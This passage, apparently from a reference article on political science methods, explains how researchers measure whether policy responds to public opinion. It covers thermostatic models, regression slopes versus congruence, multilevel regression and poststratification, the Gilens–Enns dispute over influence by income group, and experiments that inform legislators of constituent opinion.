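This is a serious problem for anyone who measures responsiveness by comparing policy with the answers to such questions. Suppose residents' wishes change in the same way in Stillwater and in Northgate, a town whose council always gives the library exactly what residents want it to have.

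| Year | Residents want | Northgate spends | Northgate residents ask for | Stillwater spends | Stillwater residents ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | $400,000 | no change | $400,000 | no change |
| 2 | $450,000 | $450,000 | no change | $400,000 | $50,000 more |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | no change | $400,000 | $100,000 more |
| 4 | $430,000 | $430,000 | no change | $400,000 | $30,000 more |

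In Northgate, spending changes while the survey answers stay the same, and in Stillwater the reverse happens. A researcher looking for a relationship between spending and the answers would therefore find zero responsiveness in both towns, even though Northgate's residents have complete influence over the budget and Stillwater's have none.

A council that responds more slowly can look even worse. Suppose residents' preferred budget rises from $400,000 to $500,000 and stays there, and the council closes half the gap each year. It spends $400,000, then $450,000, then $475,000, while residents ask for $100,000 more, then $50,000, then $25,000. Spending rises as demand for more falls. The researcher finds the correct relationship only by comparing each year's demand with the change in spending that follows it, which is always half as large.

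Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about defence and five areas of social spending, and found that support for more spending tended to fall when spending had risen. In 1980, more than half of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, said the country was spending too little on defence. Defence spending then rose rapidly, and by the middle of the decade fewer than one in five still said so. Later studies found similar reactions in other countries, and among people with different incomes, levels of education and party loyalties. The reactions varied much more from issue to issue, and on some issues did not appear.

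The pattern is evidence that people have at least a rough idea of what their government is doing, and they could hardly steer it without one. It also counts against the theory that the public simply comes to like whatever the government does, since higher spending would then make people want more of it. But it does not show that the government responds to public preferences. A thermostat whose wire to the furnace has been cut still signals for less heat when the room warms up. If a president doubled the defence budget for reasons of his own, people would probably ask for less defence, and surveys would show the same pattern. The American build-up did follow a rise in public demand, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 could have caused both by alarming voters and officials.

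For something like the minimum wage, researchers can measure *P*\* directly by asking people what amount they want. For most policies they have to infer it, and adding *R* to *P* does not work well because survey answers have no units and no reliable zero. Large majorities of Americans favour spending less on "welfare" and more on "the poor", so the same policy can seem too generous or not generous enough depending on the wording. Changes in the answers to an identical question are more trustworthy than the level of support at any one time. Researchers who estimate responsiveness from opinion data therefore often follow one question for decades and check whether policy moves after opinion does.

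## Estimating policy responsiveness from opinion data

Most statistical studies of responsiveness, whether they follow one question for decades or compare many places at once, fit some version of the line that Matsusaka uses to define it:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + error.

The slope β is the responsiveness, and the intercept α is the policy that the line predicts where people want nothing at all. If policy and preferences are in the same unit, such as dollars, subtracting preferences from both sides gives the gap between what people get and what they want:

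Policy − Preferences = α + (β − 1) × Preferences + error.

Suppose every town in a county spends $200,000 on its library plus half of whatever its residents want. Towns whose residents want $200,000, $400,000 and $600,000 then spend $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000. The slope is only 0.5, but if the amount residents want averages $400,000 across towns, the average gap is zero. Lowtide's council has a slope of 1 but a gap of $100,000 every year. Researchers therefore can't infer either the slope or the average gap from the other.

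The error matters too. Two counties could have the same line, but one county's budgets might all fall exactly on it while the other's are scattered widely around it. Residents of the second county would have much less reason to expect the budget they wanted.

Opinion and policy often have no common unit. Researchers cannot subtract an index of how liberal a state's residents are from an index of how liberal its laws are, so the intercept does not show whether the laws are too liberal, and a slope of 1 has no special meaning. Bartels (2023), in *Measuring Political Inequality*, sees this as a reason to study influence instead of congruence, because researchers can estimate a slope without a common scale, as long as their opinion data reflect the relevant preferences.

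### Slopes and matches in the same votes

Across the 4,192 votes in Matsusaka's referendum data, each extra percentage point of district support went with a 1.08-point higher chance that the legislator voted yes. He then calculated the slope and the congruence separately for each of the 33 laws in each chamber, which gave 66 cases. Differences in slope accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in congruence. Four of the cases illustrate how far apart the two can be:

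| Chamber and law | Votes that matched the district | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate, employers' health coverage (2003) | 100% | 3.93 |
| California Senate, tribal gambling (1998) | 75% | −5.88 |
| California Senate, lawsuits against insurers (1999) | 39% | 4.71 |
| North Dakota Senate, corporate farms (2015) | 36% | 6.71 |

North Dakota's senators had the steepest slope of all, and about two-thirds of them voted against their districts.

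For example, suppose support for a law is 30, 35, 40 and 45 percent in a chamber's four districts, and only the legislators from the two most supportive districts vote yes. The slope is steep, with the probability of a yes vote rising 8 percentage points for each point of support, but both yes votes go against the majority in their districts. If support is instead 55, 65, 75 and 85 percent and all four legislators vote yes, every vote matches the district's majority but the slope is zero.

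The slope can be a misleading measure of influence, as the second chamber shows. Its members may all strictly follow majority opinion and would have voted no if support had fallen below half, or they may have intended to vote yes whatever their districts thought. The slope is zero in both cases because support never fell below half in any district.

Matsusaka's clearest example of the slope failing came from comparing laws that voters upheld with laws they repealed. As one would expect, legislators had matched their districts on more of the votes on upheld laws (79.6 percent) than on repealed ones (48.8 percent). But when he compared legislators voting on the same law in the same chamber, the slope was higher for the repealed laws (3.20) than for the upheld ones (2.69).

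### Legislators and their districts

The oldest of four classic designs compares legislators with their own districts. In *Constituency Influence in Congress*, Miller and Stokes (1963) used interviews from 116 congressional districts in 1958. Members of Congress followed district opinion most closely on civil rights, moderately on social welfare, and not at all on foreign policy.

They had few interviews in each district, so they checked their samples by comparing the Democratic share of the vote among the people they interviewed with the official results, and found a correlation of 0.93. This suggests the samples were reasonably representative, but answers about policy may be less reliable than reports of votes, because people generally know which party they voted for and may not have had a settled view on foreign policy. Random error in measured opinion flattens the slope, so part of the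 difference between issues could come from that error rather than from Congress.

A link between districts and votes can arise in two ways. Voters may elect someone who already agrees with them, which political scientists call selection, or a legislator may adapt to what voters want. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, used the referendum data to compare the two. If a legislator's general ideology pointed the same way as the district's opinion of a law, 93 percent of votes matched the district. If they conflicted, only 28 percent did. He also estimated the chance of a yes vote for typical legislators on each side:

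| District support for the law | Legislator whose ideology opposes it | Legislator whose ideology favours it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 86% |
| 60% | 50% | 94% |

Raising district support from 40 to 60 percent increases the chance of a yes vote by 30 points for a legislator who opposes the policy and by 17 points for one who supports it. Replacing the opponent with the supporter increases it by 58 points when district support is 40 percent and by 45 points when it is 60 percent.

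Fear of losing the next election seemed to matter little. Legislators from closely contested districts did not match their voters more often, and those who could not run again because of term limits behaved much like the rest. Ignorance of public opinion cannot explain every mismatch either. In 2000, Alaska's legislature allowed hunters to use aircraft to hunt wolves, less than four years after voters had banned the practice. Voters repealed the law, with majorities against it in 29 of the 40 House districts.

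Choosing legislators gives voters influence, but mostly over the broad direction of policy. The mismatched votes came largely from districts whose view of a particular law departed from their usual politics, such as Republican districts that favoured a higher minimum wage. If a district changed its mind about one law but kept electing the same party, its legislator's vote would probably change less than the slope across districts suggests. How much less is uncertain, because the ideology scores are based on legislators' records, which Matsusaka acknowledges may already reflect pressure from constituents.

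### States, and opinion in small places

A legislator can vote the way their district wants and still be outvoted, so other researchers compare opinion with the laws themselves. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support in each US state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education and health care. They found that policies were highly responsive to opinion, even after controlling for other influences, but matched what the majority wanted only half the time. Both can be true if, for example, states tend to adopt a policy only once 65 percent of residents support it. More support then makes adoption more likely, but majorities smaller than 65 percent usually don't get the policy they want.

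*Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) found the same deficit in newer data, with some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was larger.

A national poll of 1,500 people may include only three from Wyoming, so researchers can't estimate opinion in each state simply by averaging its respondents' answers. They usually use *multilevel regression and poststratification* instead.

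The first step is a regression that estimates how likely each type of person in each state is to support a policy, given characteristics such as age, sex, race and education. It is "multilevel" because states with few respondents borrow information from the others. In a simplified version, a state's estimate is

*w* × (average of its own respondents) + (1 − *w*) × (prediction from the national pattern), with *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

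Here *n* is the number of respondents in the state. The constant *k* is large when opinions vary widely within a state and states are close to their predictions. If *k* is 100, Wyoming's three respondents get a weight of 3 percent, while 150 respondents in a large state get 60 percent.

The second step weights each group's estimated support by its share of the state's population. Suppose the regression estimates support at 70 percent among a state's graduates and 40 percent among everyone else. If the census shows that 30 percent of adults there are graduates, the estimate for the state is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 percent. If half the respondents in a poll were graduates, the raw average would be 55 percent, and a researcher using it would wrongly record majority support.

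The method makes it possible to study policies that nobody has polled state by state, but its estimate for Wyoming is mostly a prediction about people like those who live there. Researchers often improve the prediction by adding facts about the state, such as its vote for president. This can make opinion and policy appear linked when they are not. If the party in power writes laws to suit itself, those laws will correlate with the state's presidential vote, and therefore with an opinion estimate based on that vote, whatever residents think of the policy.

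Borrowing too much from other states also distorts the slope. Suppose true support ranges from 40 to 60 percent across states and a policy index rises by 20 points over that range, so the slope is 1. If the estimates range only from 45 to 55 percent, the slope appears to be 2. Referendum results avoid these problems, but far fewer are available, and a campaign may have changed people's minds since the legislature voted.

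### Following opinion over time

States that differ in opinion differ in many other ways, and a comparison at one moment cannot show whether policy moves when opinion does. Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, therefore followed the states from 1936 to 2014, using about 1.5 million people's answers to polls on more than 300 issues. When a state's residents were more liberal, its policies later tended to become more liberal, especially on social issues. Large shifts in policy happened gradually, through many small steps over the years.

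Caughey and Warshaw found that changes in party control of the state accounted for only a fraction of the response. They conclude that much of it came from officials who stayed in office and adapted. Matsusaka's votes suggest selection instead, but the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Matsusaka studied single votes on disputed laws, while Caughey and Warshaw studied the overall direction of policy, which can change because legislators take up different bills, even if none of them changes position on any bill. A party can also replace a conservative legislator with a moderate one without any change in party control. Voters have then selected someone new, but the response is not counted as partisan turnover.

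Responsiveness grew over the period and was stronger after 1972. According to MIT News' *People power*, it grew more outside the South, particularly on economic issues. Caughey and Warshaw were puzzled that the 1960s reforms, which removed poll taxes and let many more Southerners vote, did not seem to change responsiveness much. However, the slope describes the response to a state's public as a whole, so it could stay the same even if the group that politicians listened to changed a great deal.

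In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) used individual policies as their unit of analysis. They looked for American poll questions repeated in the same words between 1935 and 1979, identified changes in the answers, and checked whether policy changed in the same direction. It often did, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. They call this congruence, but it is closer to what Matsusaka calls responsiveness. They also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against concluding that American government was responsive in general.

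The fourth design measures general opinion instead of opinion on single issues. James Stimson combined many repeated poll questions into one series, the public *mood*, which measures how liberal Americans are in general. *Dynamic Representation* (1995), by Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson, compared the mood with what Congress, presidents and the Supreme Court did, and found that national policy followed it.

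The Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Moods Codebook* describes how researchers score the questions for similar series on particular topics. If 45 percent of respondents give the liberal answer, 30 percent the conservative one and the rest neither, the score is 45/75, or 60 percent. One topic draws on 33 questions that pollsters asked a total of 437 times between 1947 and 2011. The method relies on changes in the answers to the same question, and on how closely those changes match changes in the answers to other questions.

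Pooling so many questions smooths out the noise in any one of them and fills in years when pollsters asked few questions. It can also hide opposite shifts on different issues. If the public became more liberal on health care and more conservative on crime to the same degree, the mood would not move, and a government that ignored both changes would appear to be following it. The mood also does not correspond to a particular level of spending or set of laws, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether people got the policies they wanted.

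### Issues that pollsters leave out

All of these designs except the referendum studies depend on what pollsters choose to ask. Pollsters tend to ask about issues already in dispute. Government may match opinion less often on these issues than on routine business, in which case polls would understate its responsiveness. But pollsters also miss bills that interest groups care about and most voters have never heard of, where officials have less reason to consider the public.

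The issues missing from opinion polls can matter more than anything in the data. Suppose a legislature deals with 100 issues, pollsters ask about 30, and policy follows the majority on 20 of those. The success rate is 67 percent among polled issues, but it could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent among all 100.

Most studies start from survey questions and then look up what the government did. Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, tried to start from the full national agenda instead. He took hundreds of issues on the American agenda between 1947 and 2000 and then looked for opinion data about them. He found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes, and that the relationship was negative on prominent issues that attracted media attention. When he re-examined published work, he again found that the results depended on whether researchers started from the surveys or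 from the agenda.

Barabas's finding of a negative relationship between news coverage and responsiveness conflicts with Page and Shapiro, who found the closest link on prominent issues. The relationship could arise even if Congress does not defy the public. If a popular proposal passes, it quickly drops out of the news, but if opponents keep blocking it, it can stay in the headlines for years. The most heavily covered issues may therefore include unusually many popular proposals that failed. Even so, Barabas's result makes it hard to generalise from polled issues to government as a whole. If pollsters asked about a different selection of issues in 2030 than in 1980, the slope could also change without any change in how government responds to the public. As Barabas points out, real changes in responsiveness could also go unnoticed because pollsters had not asked about the issues where they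 happened.

### Whether opinion caused the policy

Even perfect opinion data on every issue would produce only a correlation between preferences and policy. The slope from regressing policy on preferences equals the effect of changing people's preferences if policy did not shape those preferences and nothing else influenced both, but neither condition is easy to check.

Bartels discusses a study by Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza, who found that rich democracies spend more on welfare where more people think the government should provide jobs and reduce income differences. They took this as evidence that public preferences strongly influence spending. But people who grew up with a generous welfare state may regard it as normal, so spending may also shape preferences. The thermostatic pattern is evidence against such feedback from one year to the next, but much weaker evidence against it over a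 generation.

Studies that follow opinion over time deal with part of the problem, because a policy adopted in 1990 cannot have caused the opinions of 1985. But the order of events does not rule out a shared cause, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which may have alarmed both American voters and officials. Voters may react to a threat within weeks, while a government needs a year to pass a budget, so opinion would move first even if it had no effect on policy. Leaders who persuade the public before they act would produce the same sequence.

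Researchers usually respond by adding other influences to the regression, such as the state of the economy, interest groups and the party in power. Party is the hardest of these to handle. Officials might have adopted a policy anyway because they believed in it, so leaving party out can credit voters with influence they did not have. But voters chose those officials, partly for their beliefs. If a state's residents become more liberal, elect a more liberal government and get more liberal laws, a regression that holds the governing party fixed will leave out the influence residents had by changing which party governs.

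## The dispute over responsiveness to rich and poor

The best-studied attempt to find out whose preferences affect policy compares Americans with different incomes. The political scientist Martin Gilens gathered survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 proposed changes to national policy. For each proposal, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

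The people Gilens called affluent, those at the 90th percentile of income, are not especially rich. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that a family at that percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

Proposals with more support from any one income group were more likely to become policy. The slope was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, in log-odds, a scale that keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 100 percent. These slopes don't show that each group had influence, because the groups mostly wanted the same things. Across proposals, support among the affluent had a correlation of 0.84 with support among the poor and 0.94 with support among the middle group. Even if the government had listened only to the affluent, policy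 would still have correlated with the preferences of the other two groups.

Gilens therefore kept only proposals on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. The poor and the affluent differed this much on 723 proposals, and on these the slope was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. As support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption rose from about 20 to 47 percent, while the same rise in support among the poor raised the chance from 34 to 35 percent. On the 322 proposals that divided the middle from the affluent, the slope was −0.01 for the middle and 0.47 for the affluent. Gilens concluded in 2005 that policy was "virtually unrelated to the desires" of low- and middle-income Americans when the affluent disagreed with them.

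In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page included middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups in one regression. They found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Journalists asked whether the United States was an oligarchy, and Gilens and Page discussed the question on *The Daily Show*.

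### How comparing only disagreements misleads

Enns argues that keeping only the disagreements to find out who wins them produced *Simpson's paradox*. In this paradox, combining two sets of data removes or reverses a pattern that holds within each. An imaginary government with four kinds of proposal shows how this can happen.

| Who favours it more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
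|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| The affluent | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| The poor | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| The poor | 80% | 60% | 35% |

In each half of the table, the proposals that the affluent favour more and those that the poor favour more, 40 extra points of support in either group go with 20 extra points of adoption, a slope of 0.5. A line fitted to all four rows has a slope of 0 for the poor and 0.8 for the affluent. The proposals with the most support among the poor tend to be ones they favour more than the affluent do, and in this table those proposals have a low rate of adoption whatever their support.

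Gilens's data have the same features. At any given level of support, the government adopted proposals more often if the affluent favoured them more than the poor did. The 10-point rule then widened the gap between the poor's levels of support for the two sets of proposals. If support among the poor is more than 10 points higher than among the affluent, it must be above 10 percent, and if it is more than 10 points lower, it must be below 90 percent. Proposals that the affluent favoured more also outnumbered those that the poor favoured more.

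To check whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets with the same averages, ranges and correlations as the real one. He gave support among the poor and support among the affluent the same effect on adoption, 0.164. To match the real data, he also made adoption more likely for proposals that the affluent favoured more than the poor did. Gilens's method should have produced equal slopes for the two groups, but it typically produced −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found in the real data.

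Enns then corrected the real estimates in two ways. One was to add a separate term to the regression for proposals that the affluent favoured more. The other was to discard proposals until the two sets had the same distribution of support.

| Method | Slope for the poor | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens's method | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| With a separate bonus | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| With matched distributions | 0.44 | 0.31 |

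The middle group's results are less consistent. In Enns's supplement, the group's slope is 0.66 with matching but 0.25 with the bonus, and the 0.25 slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Other researchers had used the same gap method to compare men and women. One pair found almost no relationship between women's preferences and policy, and another researcher found that policy moved against women's wishes. With the separate bonus, the slope between women's preferences and policy became positive in both cases. The gap method also made the government appear to ignore Democrats and independents. A method that finds no influence for women, Democrats, independents or anyone below the affluent is probably flawed.

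### Equal slopes without equal influence

Enns warns against concluding from the corrected slopes of 0.33 and 0.31 that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. Further simulations gave much the same slopes when only one group had any influence.

| True effect of the poor | True effect of the affluent | Estimated slope for the poor | Estimated slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
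| 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Each group's slope comes from a separate regression, so it picks up the influence of the other group, which wants nearly the same things. The imaginary government has this problem too. Let *P* and *A* be support among the poor and the affluent in percentage points, and let *k* be 1 if the affluent favour the proposal more and 0 if the poor do. Each of these rules produces every adoption rate in the first table:

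Adoption = 0.25*P* + 0.25*A* + 40*k*

Adoption = 0.5*A* + 5 + 30*k*

Adoption = 0.5*P* − 5 + 50*k*

Under the first rule both groups' support counts equally, under the second only the support of the affluent counts, and under the third only that of the poor. More proposals of the same four kinds would not help a researcher choose between the rules. But the rules predict different outcomes if people change their minds. If support among the affluent in the last row of the table rose from 60 to 70 percent, adoption would rise by 2.5 points under the first rule, by 5 points under the second, and not at all under the third.

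In Gilens's data, among proposals with equal support from the affluent, those that the affluent favoured more than the poor did had about twice the odds of adoption. Enns does not think this bonus clearly benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Because the affluent favoured the cut more than the poor did, the regression predicts a better chance of adoption, even though about 83 percent of the affluent opposed it.

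In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed, since the policies the affluent favour more still pass more often. Enns replied that this would be a different kind of advantage from responsiveness. He also thought it implausible that policymakers track the gap in support between income groups, because they lack the data and would have more reason to look for broad support.

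The influence of the affluent alone cannot easily explain the bonus. If the government responded only to the affluent, the opinions of the poor would make no difference once support among the affluent was held fixed, and there would be no bonus. If it responded to both groups, proposals that the poor liked less should do worse. Something else therefore seems to favour the policies that the affluent prefer. Robert Erikson has suggested that proposals favoured by the poor face a harder political environment, which could include interest groups, the superrich and politicians' own beliefs. If so, the affluent get their way partly through what Barry called luck. The bonus also means that rich and poor were not equally likely to get their way in Enns's simulated world, even though their slopes were equal.

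### Putting both groups in one regression

Bartels criticised the gap method in 2023, before Enns's paper. He knew of no reason why selecting cases where the groups disagree should remove the bias from leaving the other group out. He considers the method a relatively harmless shortcut in Gilens's case, because regressions that included all the groups at once led to the same conclusion. In Gilens and Page's version of such a regression, the slope was 0.03 for the middle group and 0.76 for the affluent, with a standard error of 0.08 for each.

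Earlier critics had also attacked this regression. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that it could badly underestimate the middle group's influence. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95 percent of the simulated datasets and kept an unusual few in which that influence looked weak. Bartels calls the flaws in Bashir's simulation fatal. He and Gilens also point out that correlation between two groups' preferences makes a regression's estimates less precise but does not bias them. The estimates in this regression were precise enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76.

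Enns's objection concerns a correction that Gilens and Page made first. Without it, the slope was −0.93 for the middle group and 1.66 for the affluent. Gilens and Page called these figures implausible, since they would mean that the government did the opposite of what the middle group wanted. The imaginary table produces a similar result when both groups are included in the regression. The fit is perfect, with a slope of −0.75 for the poor and 1.25 for the affluent, although none of the three rules penalises a proposal for being popular with the poor. The regression has no term for the bonus, so it attributes the bonus to the difference between the groups' preferences.

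Gilens and Page blamed their implausible figures on shared measurement error. The wording of a question, or the week's news, may push the answers of all income groups in the same direction. To estimate the size of this error, Gilens found 161 sets of questions in which pollsters had asked about similar proposals in different words within a year. The groups' answers were more closely correlated on the same version of a question than across versions, and he attributed the whole difference to shared error. He estimated that this error accounted for 17 percent of the covariance between middle-income and affluent respondents' answers, and reduced the covariance by that amount.

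Some of the difference must have other causes. Enns estimates that random sampling could account for about a fifth of it. Different wording can also draw out different opinions, not just errors. In all three income groups, support for putting companies out of business for violating privacy was 13 to 16 points lower than support for making the violations a crime. That is more plausibly a real preference for a milder penalty than an error.

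The size of the correction matters because so little separates the two groups. With a correlation of 0.94, the preferences of the affluent account for 0.94², or 88 percent, of the variation in those of the middle. A regression has to learn about the middle's separate influence from the remaining 12 percent, and small mistakes in measurement can swamp it. Enns reran Gilens and Page's regression with different corrections:

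| Correction | Slope for the middle | Slope for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error (Gilens and Page) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Random error only | 0.98 | −0.18 |
| Both | −10.02 | 11.14 |

The second row leaves shared error uncorrected, so it does not show that the middle class rules America. The third row is not credible. Enns also tried 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections for shared error in Gilens's regression with all three groups. In 12 percent of them the poor or the middle had a significant positive slope, and another 44 percent gave an implausible negative slope. Bartels is right that correlation alone does no harm, but it magnifies the effects of other mistakes. The standard error of 0.08 is calculated as if the correction were right, so it leaves out the largest source of doubt. Gilens does not appear to have replied to the 2026 paper in print.

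### Coincidence, and evidence from other countries

Part of the dispute is about whether influence matters if people get what they want anyway. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that even where the middle and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if the government represented the middle and ignored the affluent. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens accepted that ordinary Americans often get their way because they agree with the powerful, but called this a "debased and conditional form of democracy". In his own data, income groups differed greatly in apparent influence but only modestly in how often they got what they wanted. Stillwater and Lowtide illustrate the same distinction, and Gilens is asking about influence.

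Another approach is to look only at proposals on which a majority of the middle disagrees with a majority of the affluent. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found 185 such proposals and reported that each side won about half the time. Bartels replies that 185 cases are too few to reveal much about influence. He adds that in the 1,594 cases where the majorities agreed, the same researchers' regression gave a slope of 0.76 for the rich and 0.03 for the middle. But that regression also corrected for measurement error, so Enns's doubts apply to it.

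Similar findings from Europe would strengthen Gilens's case if they were independent of his method. Bartels cites several studies and concludes that large inequalities of influence exist throughout the rich democracies, so American campaign finance and weak unions cannot be the main cause. But some European researchers copied the gap method. Others used the gap itself to predict policy, which causes a different problem. A regression that includes only the gap assumes

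*β*(*A* − *P*) = *βA* − *βP*,

so it forces the two groups to have equal and opposite slopes. Any positive *β* then looks like a government that follows the affluent and defies the poor. Bartels also warns against using the gap alone. He recommends including one group's preferences as well, but Enns shows that this merely rewrites the regression with both groups and has all the same problems.

Other European results allow for different explanations. In Denmark, Mads Elkjær found that the higher people's incomes were, the more closely spending followed their preferences. He suggested that the affluent were better informed about the economy, so their preferences happened to change in line with what a government would do anyway. He and Torben Iversen found that social spending in 21 democracies followed the preferences of the middle class most closely. When Bartels added the party in power to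 that analysis, the middle class's apparent influence disappeared. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2024), a review of the whole literature by Elkjær and Klitgaard, concludes that income groups often agree, and that where they do not, the disparities are limited and are due more to party than to affluence.

Even recording what governments did involves judgement. In Boston Review, Bartels discussed George W. Bush's 2001 tax cuts, which majorities at every income level supported, although surveys also showed that most Americans would have preferred smaller cuts spread more widely. In Gilens's data, the cuts count as the government doing what people wanted, which leaves out the choice of who got the money. Bartels also objected to counting the Iraq War as a response to public opinion, because the administration had helped to create that opinion.

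### Groups that disagree more

When two groups want nearly the same thing, researchers cannot tell from outcomes alone which one a government is following. This is much less of a problem when the groups' preferences are unrelated. In Gilens's data, the preferences of the general public and business groups had a correlation of only −0.07. Enns found that policy followed both, with no statistically distinguishable difference between the slopes. This is evidence against the claim that public opinion does not matter at all, but it cannot show whose opinion matters within the public. The public's preferences have a correlation of 0.95 with those of the affluent, so a government that responded only to the affluent would also appear to respond to the public as a whole.

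The preferences of the superrich would be easier to separate from the public's than those of Gilens's affluent group. A survey of wealthy people around Chicago, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, covered 66 policy questions, and their answers had a correlation of 0.67 with the general public's. Enns uses it to show that the affluent cannot stand in for the superrich, because these figures imply that the affluent's preferences are closer to those of the middle. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they detected belonged to the truly wealthy. Testing this would require surveys of the superrich on hundreds of proposals over many years, which do not exist. Researchers can sometimes avoid having to separate the groups' existing preferences by running an experiment that changes what one group wants without changing what the others want.

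## Experiments that change preferences, information or voting rights

It is hard to run such an experiment on a whole electorate. Suppose researchers pay for a campaign about children's reading in a random half of a state's towns. Residents there come to want $20,000 more for their libraries than residents elsewhere do, and their councils spend $5,000 more. The effect of each extra dollar that residents want is then

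β = 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25.

This calculation assumes that the campaign affects budgets only by changing what residents want. But councillors see the advertisements too, and some might vote for a bigger library whatever residents think.

The effects would also be small. A good campaign might raise support for a bill by 3 percentage points. If a legislator's chance of voting yes rises by one point for each point of district support, roughly the slope in Matsusaka's referendum data, the campaign would raise that chance by 3 points. Researchers would need about 4,400 legislators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect on a closely fought bill. The United States has only about 7,400 state legislators, and they never all vote on the same bill. Experiments on persuasion, by AI or by people, therefore tend to measure only changes in opinion.

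What people want can affect policy only if they express it and officials learn about it and act on it. Researchers have more often studied these later steps than tried to change what people want. They have changed what legislators hear and studied reforms that changed whose votes count.

### Telling legislators what constituents want

In 2008 New Mexico's legislature held a special summer session on the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

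Butler and Nickerson randomised which legislators received survey results on opinion in their districts. If β₀ is the slope of votes on district opinion without the survey results and β₁ is the slope with them, the experiment estimates β₁ − β₀. A positive difference is good evidence that some legislators wanted to follow their constituents' opinions but did not know them. Neither slope is the effect of changing opinion, because opinion was not randomised and districts that favour a bill differ in other ways from districts that oppose it. To separate opinion from those differences, researchers would have to send some legislators false results, which would be unethical.

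A difference of zero would be hard to interpret. A letter with survey results would not change the library budget in Stillwater, where residents have no influence over it. It also would not change the budget in Northgate, where residents have complete influence but the council already knows what they want.

Legislators also talk to one another. Suppose receiving the results lowers a legislator's chance of voting for a bill by 30 points, and hearing about them from a colleague lowers it by 15. If everyone in the comparison group hears about them, the two groups will differ by only 15 points. In 2014 Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data and concluded that allowing for such spillovers nearly doubled the total effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) withdrew that conclusion because a coding error had treated all legislators as equally close ideologically.

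In the corrected analysis, receiving the results lowered the chance of voting for the bill by an estimated 25 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. Hearing about them indirectly lowered it by an estimated 15 points, and that interval also includes zero. Butler and Nickerson's finding concerns agreement with the district rather than votes for the bill, so these figures do not overturn it. Letters reporting strong support should raise the number of yes votes and letters reporting weak support should lower it, so an average over all the letters can hide their effect. Still, New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so one session there provides limited evidence.

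Officials elsewhere have much to learn about their voters. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that state-level politicians in both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* suggests that officials misjudge opinion because they hear more from some constituents than from others and tend to assume that voters share their own views.

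Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried to correct state legislators' mistaken beliefs about their constituents' opinions. They invited 2,346 legislators to use a website with estimates of those opinions on issues such as abortion, gun sales and the minimum wage. Only 11 percent looked at it in the first study and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

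In the first study, the website showed each legislator data on four of eight issues. Some saw estimates for their own district, and others saw figures for their region of the country as a placebo. About a fifth of those who logged in, fewer than 60 people, answered a later survey. Their guesses about public support were off by an average of 18 percentage points on issues where they had seen no data, 16 where they had seen regional figures and 18 where they had seen district estimates. With so few answers, the study could not rule out that district data reduced the error by up to a third.

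New Mexico's legislators may have been easier to influence because they faced a single decision about a rebate and few of them had a fixed position on it, whereas most American politicians settled their position on abortion long ago. The legislators in Kalla and Porter's study also had to log in to see the polling results, and those who did came disproportionately from wealthier districts. If that pattern is general, better polling could increase the influence of constituents in wealthier districts more than that of others.

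Another experiment, in Michigan, tested how contact from constituents affects legislators' votes. *Call Your Legislator* (2014), by Bergan and Cole, reports the full study. In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, Bergan (2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call asking them to support a bill were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or sex, or on how competitive the district was.

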